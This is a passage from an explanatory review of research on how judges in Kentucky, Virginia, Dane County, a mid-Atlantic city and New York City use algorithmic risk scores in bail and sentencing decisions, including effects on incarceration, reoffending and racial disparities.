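The Kentucky results fit this explanation better than the first. Judges changed their decisions even though most had apparently been using the risk levels already, and they changed them for people who were obviously low risk. The increase also appeared at every score from 0 to 13 and ranged from 10 to 20 points.

Other evidence suggests that judges worry about blame. Albright cites research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who found that judges become harsher after an unrelated local defendant is arrested for a violent crime. Milwaukee's district attorney faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail was out of line with the man's risk assessment. Albright also quotes a report that New York City judges often said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. This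 is weaker evidence, because a judge bound by law has a better excuse than one who accepted a recommendation.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) comes closer to a direct test, though not of lenient recommendations like Kentucky's. In places with competitive partisan elections, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. The timing suggests that public scrutiny affects how judges use recommendations, but it doesn't show that a lenient recommendation protects them from blame when a released defendant commits misconduct.

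Albright describes the results only as "consistent with" shared blame, and other explanations remain. One is a subtler version of the belief explanation. Kentucky's labels ranked defendants but gave no probabilities, so a judge who heard "moderate" might have imagined a 40% chance of misconduct when the actual chance was much lower. A recommendation to release everyone at that level could have led her to lower her estimate. This is less plausible for defendants with no risk factors, but judges had required money from a third of them before the law, so they evidently had some doubts that a recommendation might have eased.

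Judges may also have complied because they thought the legislature was entitled to set bail policy, or because it had persuaded them that needless detention was a more serious harm. Either motive would lead to more lenient decisions even if judges gave no thought to blame. The data don't show why judges decided as they did, so they can't separate these motives from self-protection. Shared blame also doesn't readily explain why the early effect faded, since judges could presumably still have pointed to the legislature's advice.

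It is clearer that recommendations themselves affect decisions than why they do. Albright cites older research on sentencing guidelines in which clerical errors made some recommendations too high or too low, and these errors affected the sentences. In a parallel case from immigration detention, releases fell by half after officials removed the option of recommending release, though the predictions changed at the same time.

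### The same recommendation, a smaller benefit for Black defendants

The April 2025 paper has no results by race, but Albright's earlier work does. The March 2024 version found that Black defendants gained less from the lenient recommendation than white defendants with identical scores, which widened the racial gap in bail decisions. *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, a Kentucky Law Journal article, describes a similar result from Albright's 2019 study, in which judges were more likely to override the recommendation for moderate-risk defendants who were Black.

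The size of the overall gap comes from Albright's presentation slides.

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No money bail if judges had always followed the risk levels | 91.5% | 94.8% | 3.3 points |
| No money bail in practice after the law | 36.7% | 46.0% | 9.3 points |

The first row shows what would have happened if judges had set money bail for every high-risk defendant and nobody else. Black defendants would have done slightly worse because they had somewhat higher scores. The gap under judges' actual decisions was nearly three times as wide. These are raw rates, so some of the difference could reflect the charges or other facts, but the finding for defendants with identical scores also suggests that judges' decisions widened the gap.

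Albright finds that the disparity in money bail between Black and white defendants with the same "moderate" rating comes mainly from differences between judges, rather than from individual judges treating the two groups differently. Judges whose caseloads included more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, whatever the defendant's race. When the Black share of a judge's caseload was 10 percentage points higher, the judge's response was 3.8 points smaller on average, about a quarter of the average effect.

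In a hypothetical example, two judges see only moderate-risk defendants. The first has 90 white and 10 Black defendants and sets no money bail for half of each group. The second has 50 of each and sets no money bail for 30% of each group. Neither judge treats the races differently, yet across both courts, 60 of 140 white defendants (43%) avoid money bail, compared with 20 of 60 Black defendants (33%). This is still selective adherence at the state level, and a fairness test of the scores alone would not detect it.

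Albright looked at whether the judges' race, sex and experience, the competitiveness of their elections, past misconduct rates, or county population and crime could explain why some responded less. One tentative explanation in the slides is that a recommendation may give judges less political protection from blame in more racially mixed places. That would extend the shared-blame account, but the evidence is a correlation between caseloads and responses. Judges in those counties might differ in other ways, including how harshly they view defendants.

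During the years Albright studied, the forms judges could consult listed defendants' race and ethnicity. Kentucky has since removed that information, but judges can still sometimes guess a defendant's race from a name and a county. Even if they couldn't, hiding race would do little to narrow a racial gap that depends mostly on which judge takes the call.

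## Virginia: how judges used risk scores in sentencing

Virginia gives risk scores to judges sentencing people for felonies, whereas Kentucky's judges heard risk levels when they set bail. Risk is only one consideration in sentencing, because a sentence is also a punishment.

The scores came from a 1994 reform. Legislators abolished parole, made prisoners serve at least 85% of their sentences and lengthened the sentences for violent crimes. To free up prison beds, they also set a goal of keeping 25% of non-violent offenders out of jail and prison. A new body, the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission, had to find a way to choose those offenders.

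### A box marked "Alternative Punishment"

The commission studied 1,500 non-violent offenders to see which facts were associated with a new felony conviction within three years of returning to the community. A 2019 draft of Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* lists the facts the commission chose: the type of offence, any additional offences, sex, age, employment, marital status, recent arrests or confinement, earlier felony convictions and earlier time in jail or prison. After a pilot in six court circuits, the commission introduced a revised tool statewide on July 1, 2002.

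The tool covers people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who have no violent convictions and for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. The commission set a cut-off meant to pick out the 25% with the lowest risk. If a defendant scored below it, the front page of the judge's worksheets had a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The alternative was probation or another sentence without custody. For someone facing more than 12 months in prison, it could also be a shorter stay in jail. Both count as *diversion*.

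Virginia's guidelines are voluntary, but a judge who sentences outside them must give a written reason. When diversion was recommended, both diversion and the usual jail or prison term complied with the guidelines. A judge could therefore ignore the recommendation without explaining why, whereas judges in Kentucky had to give at least a brief reason.

### Sentences changed, but the totals did not

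*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), the final version of the study, concludes that judges responded to the scores, but with no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. Many of the supporting figures are in Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023). The main data are 64,675 felony cases from July 2000 to June 2004, two years on either side of the launch. About 24,000 of the defendants were eligible for a score, and the rest serve as the control group.

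Part of the evidence that judges responded to the scores comes from comparing defendants just above and just below the cut-off. Those just above it received sentences about 1.75 months longer, compared with an average sentence of 10.7 months. They were also 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, according to the draft.

A second test looks beyond the cut-off. Nobody had scored the people sentenced before July 2002, so Stevenson and Doleac predicted scores from the information in their files. Judges were already giving longer sentences to people with higher predicted scores, and after the launch this relationship became about a quarter stronger. (This test has no control group, so it is weaker evidence by itself.)

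The table shows the net effect on eligible defendants, compared with ineligible ones. The ranges are 95% intervals calculated from the appendix's standard errors.

| Outcome | Before the tool | Estimated change | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to jail or prison | 79% | +1.0 points | −0.7 to +2.7 |
| Average sentence | 9.3 months | +0.2 months | −0.2 to +0.6 |
| New felony conviction within three years of sentencing | 19% | +0.8 points | −0.3 to +1.9 |

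These estimates are fairly precise. Their range excludes a fall in incarceration of even 1 percentage point, whereas the legislature had hoped to divert a quarter of non-violent offenders.

Virginia's risk tool only ever recommended leniency, but it didn't make sentencing more lenient overall. Stevenson and Doleac explain that judges reacted both when the tool recommended leniency and when it didn't. They locked up fewer of the low-risk defendants and more of the others, and the two changes cancelled out. The same may have happened with Pennsylvania's parole forecasts.

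That swap should have reduced crime if the tool was identifying the right people, but reconvictions did not fall. In the draft, they rose by a statistically significant 1 percentage point, but the final estimate of 0.8 points is not significant. When Stevenson and Doleac counted the three years from release instead of from sentencing, reconvictions rose by 1.6 points, which chance would not easily explain, though new felony charges showed no clear change. This evidence is too weak to conclude that the tool increased crime, but there is no sign that it reduced it.

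This section uses "judges" as shorthand for everyone who shaped a sentence, including prosecutors. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, and prosecutors often negotiated the sentence with the worksheets in front of them. Court staff filled in the risk worksheet for only about 70% of the people who seemed eligible, which would shrink any measured effect.

In a 2018 brief on Kentucky and Virginia for the American Constitution Society, the two economists asked whether the way a state chooses its judges affects how often they reject lenient recommendations. Kentucky elects its judges, while Virginia's legislature appoints them for eight-year terms. Pressure from voters therefore can't be the only reason judges reject these recommendations, although Virginia does elect its prosecutors.

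### Youth raises the score and softens the sentence

Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score, more than the 9 points added for having been locked up five or more times as an adult. The weights make sense for prediction because young people reoffend more. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they see young people as more impulsive, more easily led and so less to blame.

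The two ideas conflict when a judge sentences, say, a 20-year-old for selling drugs. His age pushes his score over the cut-off, so his box is left unticked, but it also makes the judge reluctant to lock him up. In the draft, Stevenson and Doleac found that defendants under 23 were 15 percentage points less likely to be rated low risk than older defendants with the same recommended sentence. Yet judges diverted them 6 to 7 percentage points more often than older defendants with the same score, whether or not the box was ticked.

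The final appendix shows the same pattern in sentence lengths. When the same judge sentenced people with the same score and recommended sentence, those under 23 received sentences about 23% shorter than older people did.

Part of that difference may reflect lighter criminal records rather than leniency towards the young. The tool adds points for youth, so a 20-year-old with the same score as a 45-year-old must have fewer points from other factors, often because he has a lighter record. A judge who ignored age would then appear to favour the young. The comparison holds the recommended sentence constant, which should account for much of the difference in records but perhaps not all of it. In either case, the judge isn't giving youth the weight that the tool gives it.

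After the tool's launch, young defendants' chance of incarceration still rose by 4 to 5 percentage points relative to older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac argue that the rise would have been much larger if judges had treated age as the tool did, and that judges' leniency toward the young helps to explain why crime did not fall. Locking up the riskiest people can't reduce crime much if judges are unwilling to lock up many of them.

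They also tested whether judges departed from the score because they had spotted risks it missed. They built a second risk score from fuller records, and it did not predict which recommendations judges would reject. The departures therefore don't look like corrections to the tool's forecasts, though judges might have known things that weren't in any record.

### Race: no clear change statewide, a wider gap in some courts

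Race isn't an input to the risk score, but white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be rated low risk than Black defendants with the same recommended sentence. Earlier incarceration, employment, sex and marital status contributed most to the difference in scores.

Across the state, the tool did not measurably widen the racial gap in sentences. In Stevenson and Doleac's final figures, Black defendants' sentences grew by 0.6 months relative to white defendants', with a range from a small decrease to an increase of 1.4 months, so a moderate widening is possible. The result differs from the one for age, probably because judges were already sentencing Black defendants more harshly before they had scores, and the scores pushed sentences in the same direction.

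In the draft, Stevenson and Doleac looked separately at the half of judges whose sentences changed most at the cut-off, and who therefore seemed to rely on the tool most. In these judges' courts, Black defendants' sentences grew by about 17% relative to white defendants' after the launch. The increase was statistically significant under five of the six definitions of this group that they tried. They called it a red flag but hesitated to generalise, since these judges may differ from their colleagues in other ways. The final version's abstract omits the finding, and its appendix has no tests for this group.

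Higher scores explain only part of that gap. The rest arose because judges were more willing to overlook a high score when the defendant was white. Across the whole state, Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer than white defendants with the same score, recommended sentence and judge, according to the final appendix. Albright similarly found that lenient recommendations in Kentucky widened the racial gap between defendants with identical scores.

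### If judges had followed every recommendation

Judges diverted only 44% of the people the tool recommended for diversion. Stevenson and Doleac therefore simulated full compliance in several ways. In a strict version, everyone rated low risk avoids jail and prison. In a milder one, low-risk people who were facing prison get 12 months in jail instead. Other defendants keep their actual sentences.

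| Change in the share sent to jail or prison | What happened | Strict version | Milder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eligible defendants | +1 point | −19 points | −7 points |
| Under-23s relative to older defendants | +4 to +5 points | +12 points | +8 points |
| Black defendants relative to white defendants | −3 to 0 points | +3 points | 0 points |

The final version gives the first row more prominence than the draft did. According to its abstract, strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but led to "increased sentences for youth". In these two simulations, the disadvantage to young people is mostly that their incarceration rate falls less than older defendants' rate does. If under-23s made up about 27% of eligible defendants, the strict version would have cut their incarceration rate by roughly 10 percentage points and older defendants' rate by 22.

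The effect of risk scores on racial disparities in sentencing depends on how differently courts treat people above and below the cut-off. Any racial gap in scores leads to a large gap in sentences if low scorers go home and high scorers go to prison, but the gap in incarceration hardly changes if low scorers instead get a shorter stay in jail.

None of this includes the crimes that diverted people might commit. In the draft, defendants just above the cut-off were 8 percentage points less likely than those just below to face a new felony charge within three years, presumably because more of them were behind bars for longer. The true effect is probably smaller, since their incarceration rate was only about 6 percentage points higher. Still, the result suggests that diverting everyone at low risk would have caused some additional crime, at least in the short run.

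### The influence faded

The jump in sentences at the cut-off was largest in the first two years. For later periods, Stevenson and Doleac mostly could not distinguish it from zero. The share of low-risk defendants whom judges diverted also gradually fell, from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. The commission raised the cut-off by three points in July 2004, so slightly riskier people counted as low-risk, but this affected too few defendants to explain much of the decline.

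The draft suggests that either the effects of novelty and training wore off, or judges tried the tool and didn't find it useful. A survey it cites gives some support to the second explanation. Only half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered the results, and one said of risk assessment, "I also don't go to psychics". Judges may also have started reading the full score inside the worksheets instead of relying on the tick, which would shrink the jump at the cut-off without reducing the tool's influence. The falling diversion rate makes that less likely.

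Kentucky's judges also drifted back to their old habits, so the estimates from Virginia's first two years are probably close to the largest effect the tool ever had. In 2013 the commission removed the socio-economic factors, and Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that this changed sentences, racial gaps or reoffending. The agenda for a September 2025 commission meeting lists a proposed new risk assessment for fraud and larceny (Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission, 2025).

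### Whether judges wasted the tool

One reading of this evidence is that Virginia's judges undermined a useful tool. The legislature wanted fewer low-risk people incarcerated, and the tool identified them, but judges incarcerated most of them anyway or incarcerated others in their place.

The tool's potential usefulness is doubtful, though. It scored 0.58 on an accuracy measure where 0.5 is a coin flip, while the pretrial tools scored 0.64 to 0.73. Stevenson and Doleac consider it sound because a far more complex model that used many more facts reached only 0.59. They attribute the low scores to the tool covering only people convicted of minor non-violent felonies, who are hard to tell apart. The low accuracy is therefore not the commission's fault, but it means that judges who disregarded the score gave up fairly little information.

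Judges may instead have been pursuing lawful aims that the tool leaves out. Virginia's guidelines let them weigh blame as well as risk, and the departures that favoured young people and women fit this explanation much better than carelessness. Stevenson and Doleac lean towards it, describing the departures as "suggestive of alternative objectives". If they are right, earlier studies that counted every release of a high-risk young person as a judge's mistake overstated how much algorithms could improve decisions.

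This second reading explains the crime result better than the incarceration result. Judges could be lenient towards a 20-year-old with a high score without jailing a 50-year-old with a low one. Some may have thought the older defendant deserved jail whatever his risk, which the law allowed. But judges didn't have to give a written reason for ignoring the tick, so the state's records don't show whether they did so out of considered judgment or habit. No lawful aim explains why Black defendants received longer sentences than white defendants with the same score.

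## Bail courts: whether scores and overrides make decisions more accurate

Virginia's data don't show whether judges who departed from the score were making mistakes. Bail decisions are easier to check than sentences. State laws differ on what a bail judge may consider, but the main question is usually whether the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Researchers can therefore check whether a risk score helps judges predict these outcomes, and whether judges predict them better than the score when they override it.

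### Dane County: the printout did change some decisions

In the Dane County trial, the judge saw the PSA printout in randomly selected cases before choosing between cash bail and a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court with no money paid. The overall rate of cash bail was almost the same with and without the printout, so the printout seemed to have no influence.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues looked at the same 1,891 cases more closely in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025). The table below uses the counts from the 2024 version of their paper.

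| | Judge had no printout | Judge had the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail when the recommendation was a signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Cash bail when the recommendation was cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge matched the recommendation about 70% of the time without seeing it, so the printout did not cause most of the agreement. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% as the rate for judges who saw the scores, but the rate calculated from the counts is 75.5%.) Seeing the printout raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, which is more than chance would easily produce. The judge became more lenient when the printout recommended leniency and harsher when it recommended cash bail. These shifts cancelled out overall, as they did in Virginia.

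The shift is small partly because the judge had other information. Imai and colleagues report that every file included a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Defence lawyers sometimes described the defendant's job and family, and prosecutors sometimes added details about the record.

### Counting errors that nobody can observe

A judge deciding on bail can err by giving a signature bond to someone who is then arrested, or by setting cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Court records show the first error but not the second, because of the selective labels problem.

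Random assignment gives Ben-Michael and colleagues a way to measure the change in both errors. Suppose that 70 of every 100 defendants would have no new arrest if they got a signature bond. Chance formed the two groups, so that number should be about the same in each. Every one of the 70 gets either a signature bond, which the records show, or needless cash bail. If the judge gives signature bonds to 50 of them without the printout and to 53 with it, needless cash bail must have fallen from 20 to 17. The drop of 3 would be the same if the true number were 75 instead of 70, so the researchers never need to know it. In general,

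$$\Delta(\text{needless cash bail}) = -\,\Delta(\text{signature bond and no new arrest})$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the group with the printout and the group without it. The method assumes that the printout affects a defendant's behaviour only through the judge's decision. That is reasonable as long as defendants don't know whether the judge had one.

Imai and colleagues published the necessary counts, from a slightly older version of the data.

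| | No printout (943 cases) | Printout (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new arrest | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |

With the printout, releases followed by an arrest were 1.1 percentage points lower and needless cash bail was 0.7 points lower, so total errors were just under 2 points lower. The margin of error on these raw counts is about 7 points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjust for the defendants' characteristics and also find no significant change in either kind of error, whether overall, by race or by sex, and they describe their estimates as relatively precise. The raw counts rule out a large improvement, but not a gain of a few points, which might well justify the cost of a printout.

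### Why the score alone was harsher

No defendant in the trial had bail set by the PSA alone. But Ben-Michael and colleagues know what the PSA recommended in every case, so they can still put limits on what the results would have been if judges had always followed it.

Following the recommendation would have changed the decision only where the judge disagreed with it. In the cases without a printout, this happened 284 times. The judge gave signature bonds to 195 people when the recommendation was cash bail, and set cash bail for 89 people when the recommendation was a signature bond.

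The records show how the 195 behaved, but nobody knows how the other 89 would have behaved. Suppose, for illustration, that 78 of the 195 were arrested and 117 were not. Following the recommendations would then have meant needless cash bail for those 117. If none of the 89 would have been arrested, the recommendations would have spared all of them needless cash bail, for a net increase of 28. If all 89 would have been arrested, the recommendations would have spared nobody, and the net increase would be 117. Needless cash bail rises in either case, but the recommendations might prevent enough arrests to make up for it.

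The trial's results look much like this example. Following the recommendations alone would have led to substantially more needless cash bail than the judge's own decisions. The difference in releases followed by an arrest was mostly too uncertain to tell which did better. For non-white defendants, the total error rate was also significantly higher under the recommendations.

Whether the judge did better overall than the recommendations depends on how bad one considers needless cash bail compared with a release that ends in a new arrest. The evidence clearly favours the judge if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad. Below that ratio, the evidence favours neither. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the recommendations were clearly better.

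This is weaker evidence against the score than it appears. The PSA's recommendation was cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge set it in 25% when deciding without the printout. A rule that recommends cash bail more often will also tend to recommend it more often when it isn't needed, however good its predictions. The strictness comes from the county's grid, not from the scores. *Pretrial Decision-Making Matrices*, an analysis of how grids are designed, finds that they also tend to give the charge more weight than the risk score. It estimates that risk scores probably explain only 20% to 36% of the variation in bail decisions when judges follow the grid at typical rates.

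Ben-Michael and colleagues ran a similar comparison with Llama 3, an open language model from 2024. They gave it the facts that go into the PSA and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It, too, was harsher than the judge, and it made more errors overall. The test used one prompt and no other information from the case file, so it provides little evidence of what a newer model could do with the whole file.

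They also looked for the kinds of case where the printout would help the judge. The best rule they found was to provide it only for defendants with high scores and a violence flag, but this would have reduced the error rate by just 1 percentage point.

The trial covered one county and apparently one judge, though Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* refers to court commissioners in the plural. Another judge might use the printout better, or ignore it. The 1,891 cases are only about 40% of those enrolled, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present their results as an illustration of the method. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarised the final report for the county, but the 2025 paper still used the interim data.

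Dane County ended randomization without waiting for either. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), a December 2019 memo, announced that from January 3, 2020, staff would print the scores for all eligible defendants in custody.

### Overrides by 62 judges in a mid-Atlantic city

A trial with one judge can't show whether some judges use scores better than others. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases decided by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's own tool gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for defendants who scored 6 on new-arrest risk, about 16% of cases, and release for all others, in many cases with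 regular check-ins.

Judges overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 12% of those for release and 54% of those for detention. They still took the tool into account, since release rates dropped by about 14 percentage points where the score for new arrests rose from 5 to 6.

A judge may override a risk tool because her values differ, accepting its ranking of defendants by risk but preferring to release more of them, or because she believes a particular defendant's score is factually wrong. Angelova and colleagues isolate the second reason by holding the release rate constant. They compare a judge who releases 83 of every 100 defendants with a rule that releases the 83 with the lowest scores. A judge who departed from the tool's recommendations only by being more lenient would do exactly as well as the rule. If the defendants she releases have more arrests and missed court dates than those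 the rule would release, her overrides have made her decisions less accurate.

The judge jailed some of the 83 people whom the rule would release, so we can't observe whether they would have committed misconduct if released. Angelova and colleagues used the city's rota to estimate this, because it assigned defendants arrested at about the same time to different judges more or less by chance. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low score. For defendants below each cut-off, the researchers plotted misconduct against release rates and extended the line to the point where a judge would release all of them. The misconduct rate at that point is their estimate for the whole group, including the people whom stricter judges jailed.

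By this measure, misconduct among the people judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than under the rule, an increase of about 15%. Judges released about 830 of every 1,000 defendants, so the difference amounts to roughly 20 more people who missed court or were arrested. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random.

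The 90% figure depends heavily on the extended line. Without any assumptions about jailed defendants, the share of underperforming judges could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. The researchers got similar answers when they drew the line in different ways, and when they extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and put limits on the rest. The broad finding is therefore fairly convincing, but the exact percentage is less certain. The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify the best 10%.

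Another study in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review, by Rambachan, estimates that at least 20% of bail judges make systematic mistakes about risk. This doesn't contradict the 90% figure, because it is a minimum and comes from a different dataset, but it is a reason not to treat 90% as typical of bail judges everywhere.

The city's bail judges who underperform by this measure are less likely to be pursuing some other goal than Virginia's judges, who may have been doing so when they were lenient with young defendants. The law allows the bail judges to consider only the risk of pretrial misconduct, and their instructions explicitly include this limit. Angelova and colleagues also found similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests, and when they looked separately at defendants of different races and ages and those facing different charges.

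The results do not necessarily conflict with those from Dane County, where the judge did better than the recommendations at avoiding needless cash bail. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with an equally strict rule, while the Dane County study compared a judge with a stricter rule. A tool can rank defendants better than a judge does and still produce more needless detention if officials set its cut-off too low.

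### What set the better judges apart

The better judges were similar to the others in demographics, political affiliation and years of experience, and their release rates varied just as widely. The one notable difference was that far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement.

They also overrode the tool about as often as the others for defendants with similar records and scores. The difference was in how they used information the tool leaves out, such as details of the charge, the defendant's housing, and warnings from pretrial staff.

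To test whether judges benefited from information the tool lacked, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate the judges' release decisions using only the facts available to the tool. Defendants released by the better judges had lower misconduct rates than those the model imitating them would have released, so the additional information must have helped these judges. For the weaker judges, misconduct rates were higher than under the model, so they would have done better by applying their own habits consistently and ignoring everything else in the file.

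The weaker judges were too suspicious of defendants with out-of-state addresses, which predict little, and gave too little weight to staff warnings, which predict more. They also set money bail more often, which sorts defendants poorly by risk because release depends on whether they can pay rather than on how dangerous they are. The better judges were more likely to order drug treatment or counselling.

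Albright cites these researchers' finding that judges become harsher after an unrelated defendant is arrested for a violent crime. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study, reports that the weaker judges' release rate fell by up to about 12 percentage points in the work periods after they heard such a case. The better judges showed no such drop. The additional people whom the weaker judges detained were mostly low-risk, and misconduct did not measurably fall.

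Angelova and colleagues also asked the judges which factors mattered when they set money bail. The better and weaker judges gave similar answers about the facts that the tool uses. The weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors, including race, while the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and ability to pay. These differences are suggestive at most, because the study included only 62 judges, with perhaps six in the better group.

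The city is also unusual because judges generally decided before the hearing, based on a written report. Hearings were held by video link and lasted under five minutes, and prosecutors almost never attended. Judges who question defendants in person have more information, which could improve their overrides or just add noise.

### Judges who follow release recommendations more often

RAND compared judges who often accept release recommendations with judges who seldom do. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found that 15% of judges followed these recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. The area a judge represented, along with the judge's age and previous occupation, helped predict the rate, but the characteristics the researchers could observe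 explained only half of the variation.

The judges with high rates released more than three times as many defendants as the judges with low rates, but the share of assigned defendants who reoffended, apparently including those detained, did not differ. This is a stronger result than finding the same reoffending rate among released defendants alone, because releasing three times as many people at the same rate would normally mean three times as many new offences. Racial gaps in detention were also smaller among judges who followed the recommendations more often.

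Anwar and colleagues conclude that if the stricter judges followed more release recommendations, more people could be released with no effect on public safety. This fits the finding that most overrides in the mid-Atlantic city were poor. But a lenient judge will match most release recommendations whether or not she reads them, so the study in effect compares lenient judges with strict ones. It supports the claim that the stricter judges were detaining people needlessly, but it is weaker evidence that showing those judges a score, or urging them to follow it, would change their decisions.

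### New York City after the pandemic

All the court data from Dane County and the mid-Atlantic city predate the pandemic. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) covers 251,917 decisions from 2021 to 2023.

New York's assessment scores defendants from 0 to 25 on how likely they are to attend every court date. State law requires judges to address the risk that a defendant will miss court, and bars them from setting bail because they think someone is dangerous. Staff interview defendants in the holding cells, and the judge, prosecutor and defence receive the result. The recommendation is to release the person without conditions, to consider all options, or not to release the person without conditions. On the usual accuracy measure, the assessment scored 0.796 on cases from 2022 and 2023, well above the scores of the other pretrial tools.

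| Most serious charge | Recommended for release without conditions | Judge agreed when it was recommended | Judge agreed when it was not recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 30% | 96% |
| Non-violent felony | 77% | 51% | 89% |
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 83% | 75% |

In felony cases, judges nearly always agreed with advice against release but often departed from advice in favour of it. They agreed with advice to release least often for firearm and weapons charges, a category of violent felony, where they released 11% of the people recommended for release.

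A serious charge is a poor reason to expect someone to miss court. Among people charged with a violent felony whom the assessment recommended for release and who were free before trial, 92% attended every court date, compared with 90% for all charges. These figures exclude people held in jail, who might have had worse attendance. But the assessment already applies a stricter standard to violent felony defendants with some borderline scores, so it is hard to argue that it fails to account for the charge.

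Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues found the same habit among judges, who tended to release high-risk people facing minor charges and to treat low-risk people as risky when the charge was serious. Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. In the study's simulation, an algorithm could have cut pretrial misconduct, mainly missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people.

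Decisions also depended on the borough. Judges in the Bronx released 72% of people with non-violent felony charges who were recommended for release, compared with 39% to 43% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. Bronx judges were also the most likely to release people whom the assessment had not recommended for release, so they seem to have been more lenient, except in violent cases, rather than more reliant on the assessment.

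As Goh and colleagues acknowledge, none of these rates show influence, because judges may never have looked at the assessment.

Judges have agreed with the assessment less often over time. In violent felony cases with a recommendation for release, they granted release 44% of the time in early 2020, 33% by the end of that year, and 30% in 2023. In Queens, the rate fell from 38% to 27% between 2021 and 2023. Because of the pandemic and repeated changes to the state's bail law, the decline cannot be attributed to judges losing interest in the assessment.

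### The racial gap in New York's decisions

The assessment recommended release for 78% of Black and Hispanic defendants and 77% of white defendants charged with violent felonies. Judges then treated defendants with that recommendation differently by race.

| Violent felony defendants recommended for release | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released without conditions | 26% | 32% | 43% |
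| Bail set | 44% | 39% | 29% |

(Most of the remaining defendants had supervised release.)

This large gap arises after the assessment is complete. Goh and colleagues attribute it to judges giving too much weight to criminal history and unstable housing. The assessment already counts both, so a judge who marks someone down again for an old conviction is counting it twice. After a favourable recommendation, people with no current address were a little over half as likely to be released as people with stable housing.

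Double-counting explains only part of the gap, however. When Goh and colleagues controlled for these factors and others, the 17-point difference in release between Black and white defendants shrank to 9 points, and the 15-point difference in bail shrank to 6. Some of the remaining gap could come from differences in charges, because the data group together offences as different as robbery and homicide, and some could come from racial bias. Either way, this is selective adherence, and it resembles Albright's finding in Kentucky that defendants with the same scores had different chances of avoiding money bail.

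Goh and colleagues recommend training judges in how the assessment works and regularly telling them what happens to defendants after release. That seems sensible, particularly because a judge rarely learns that someone she jailed would have returned to court. It would help less with judges who already understand the assessment but have other worries.

### Why judges and court staff override

Some overrides have a legal basis. Under New York's statute, decisions should aim to secure a person's return to court, but judges must also consider a long list of factors, several of which the assessment omits. In 2022 the legislature added to the list a history of using or possessing a firearm and whether the alleged crime caused serious harm. A judge who refuses to release someone on a gun charge may be following that list, even if the factor doesn't help predict court attendance.

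Other overrides reflect a different view of the evidence. Anwar and colleagues found that judges who departed from recommendations often did so because they penalised criminal history and the grade of the charge more than the tool did. Prosecutors may also affect decisions. Goh and colleagues cite older research in which prosecutors' requests strongly influenced bail, and suggest that each district attorney's policies may help to explain the differences between boroughs. Prosecutors' influence can't explain the poor overrides in the mid-Atlantic city, because prosecutors were almost never present there.

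Pretrial officers can also override recommendations, outside the courtroom and out of public view. In the mid-Atlantic city, officers recommended a departure from the tool in about 8% of cases, with a supervisor's approval, and almost always towards detention. Angelova and colleagues reproduce one such report. The defendant scored 4 for new arrests and 5 for missed court dates, which led to a recommendation of release with in-person check-ins. The officer advised against it, citing a threat to a victim or the community, signs of mental illness, and an open case on similar charges. The judge therefore had conflicting advice on the same page and could cite either recommendation.

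A judge who has already decided to detain a defendant can cite a high score to justify the decision and leave out a low one. The record would then suggest that the decision rested on evidence, although the score had no influence on it.

Judges' stated reasons are a limited guide to how they decide. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment, a rule with two factors best described most participants' bail decisions. Judges may sincerely believe that they override a score after considering all the circumstances, when one or two facts would have led them to the same decision.

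### What the reviews conclude

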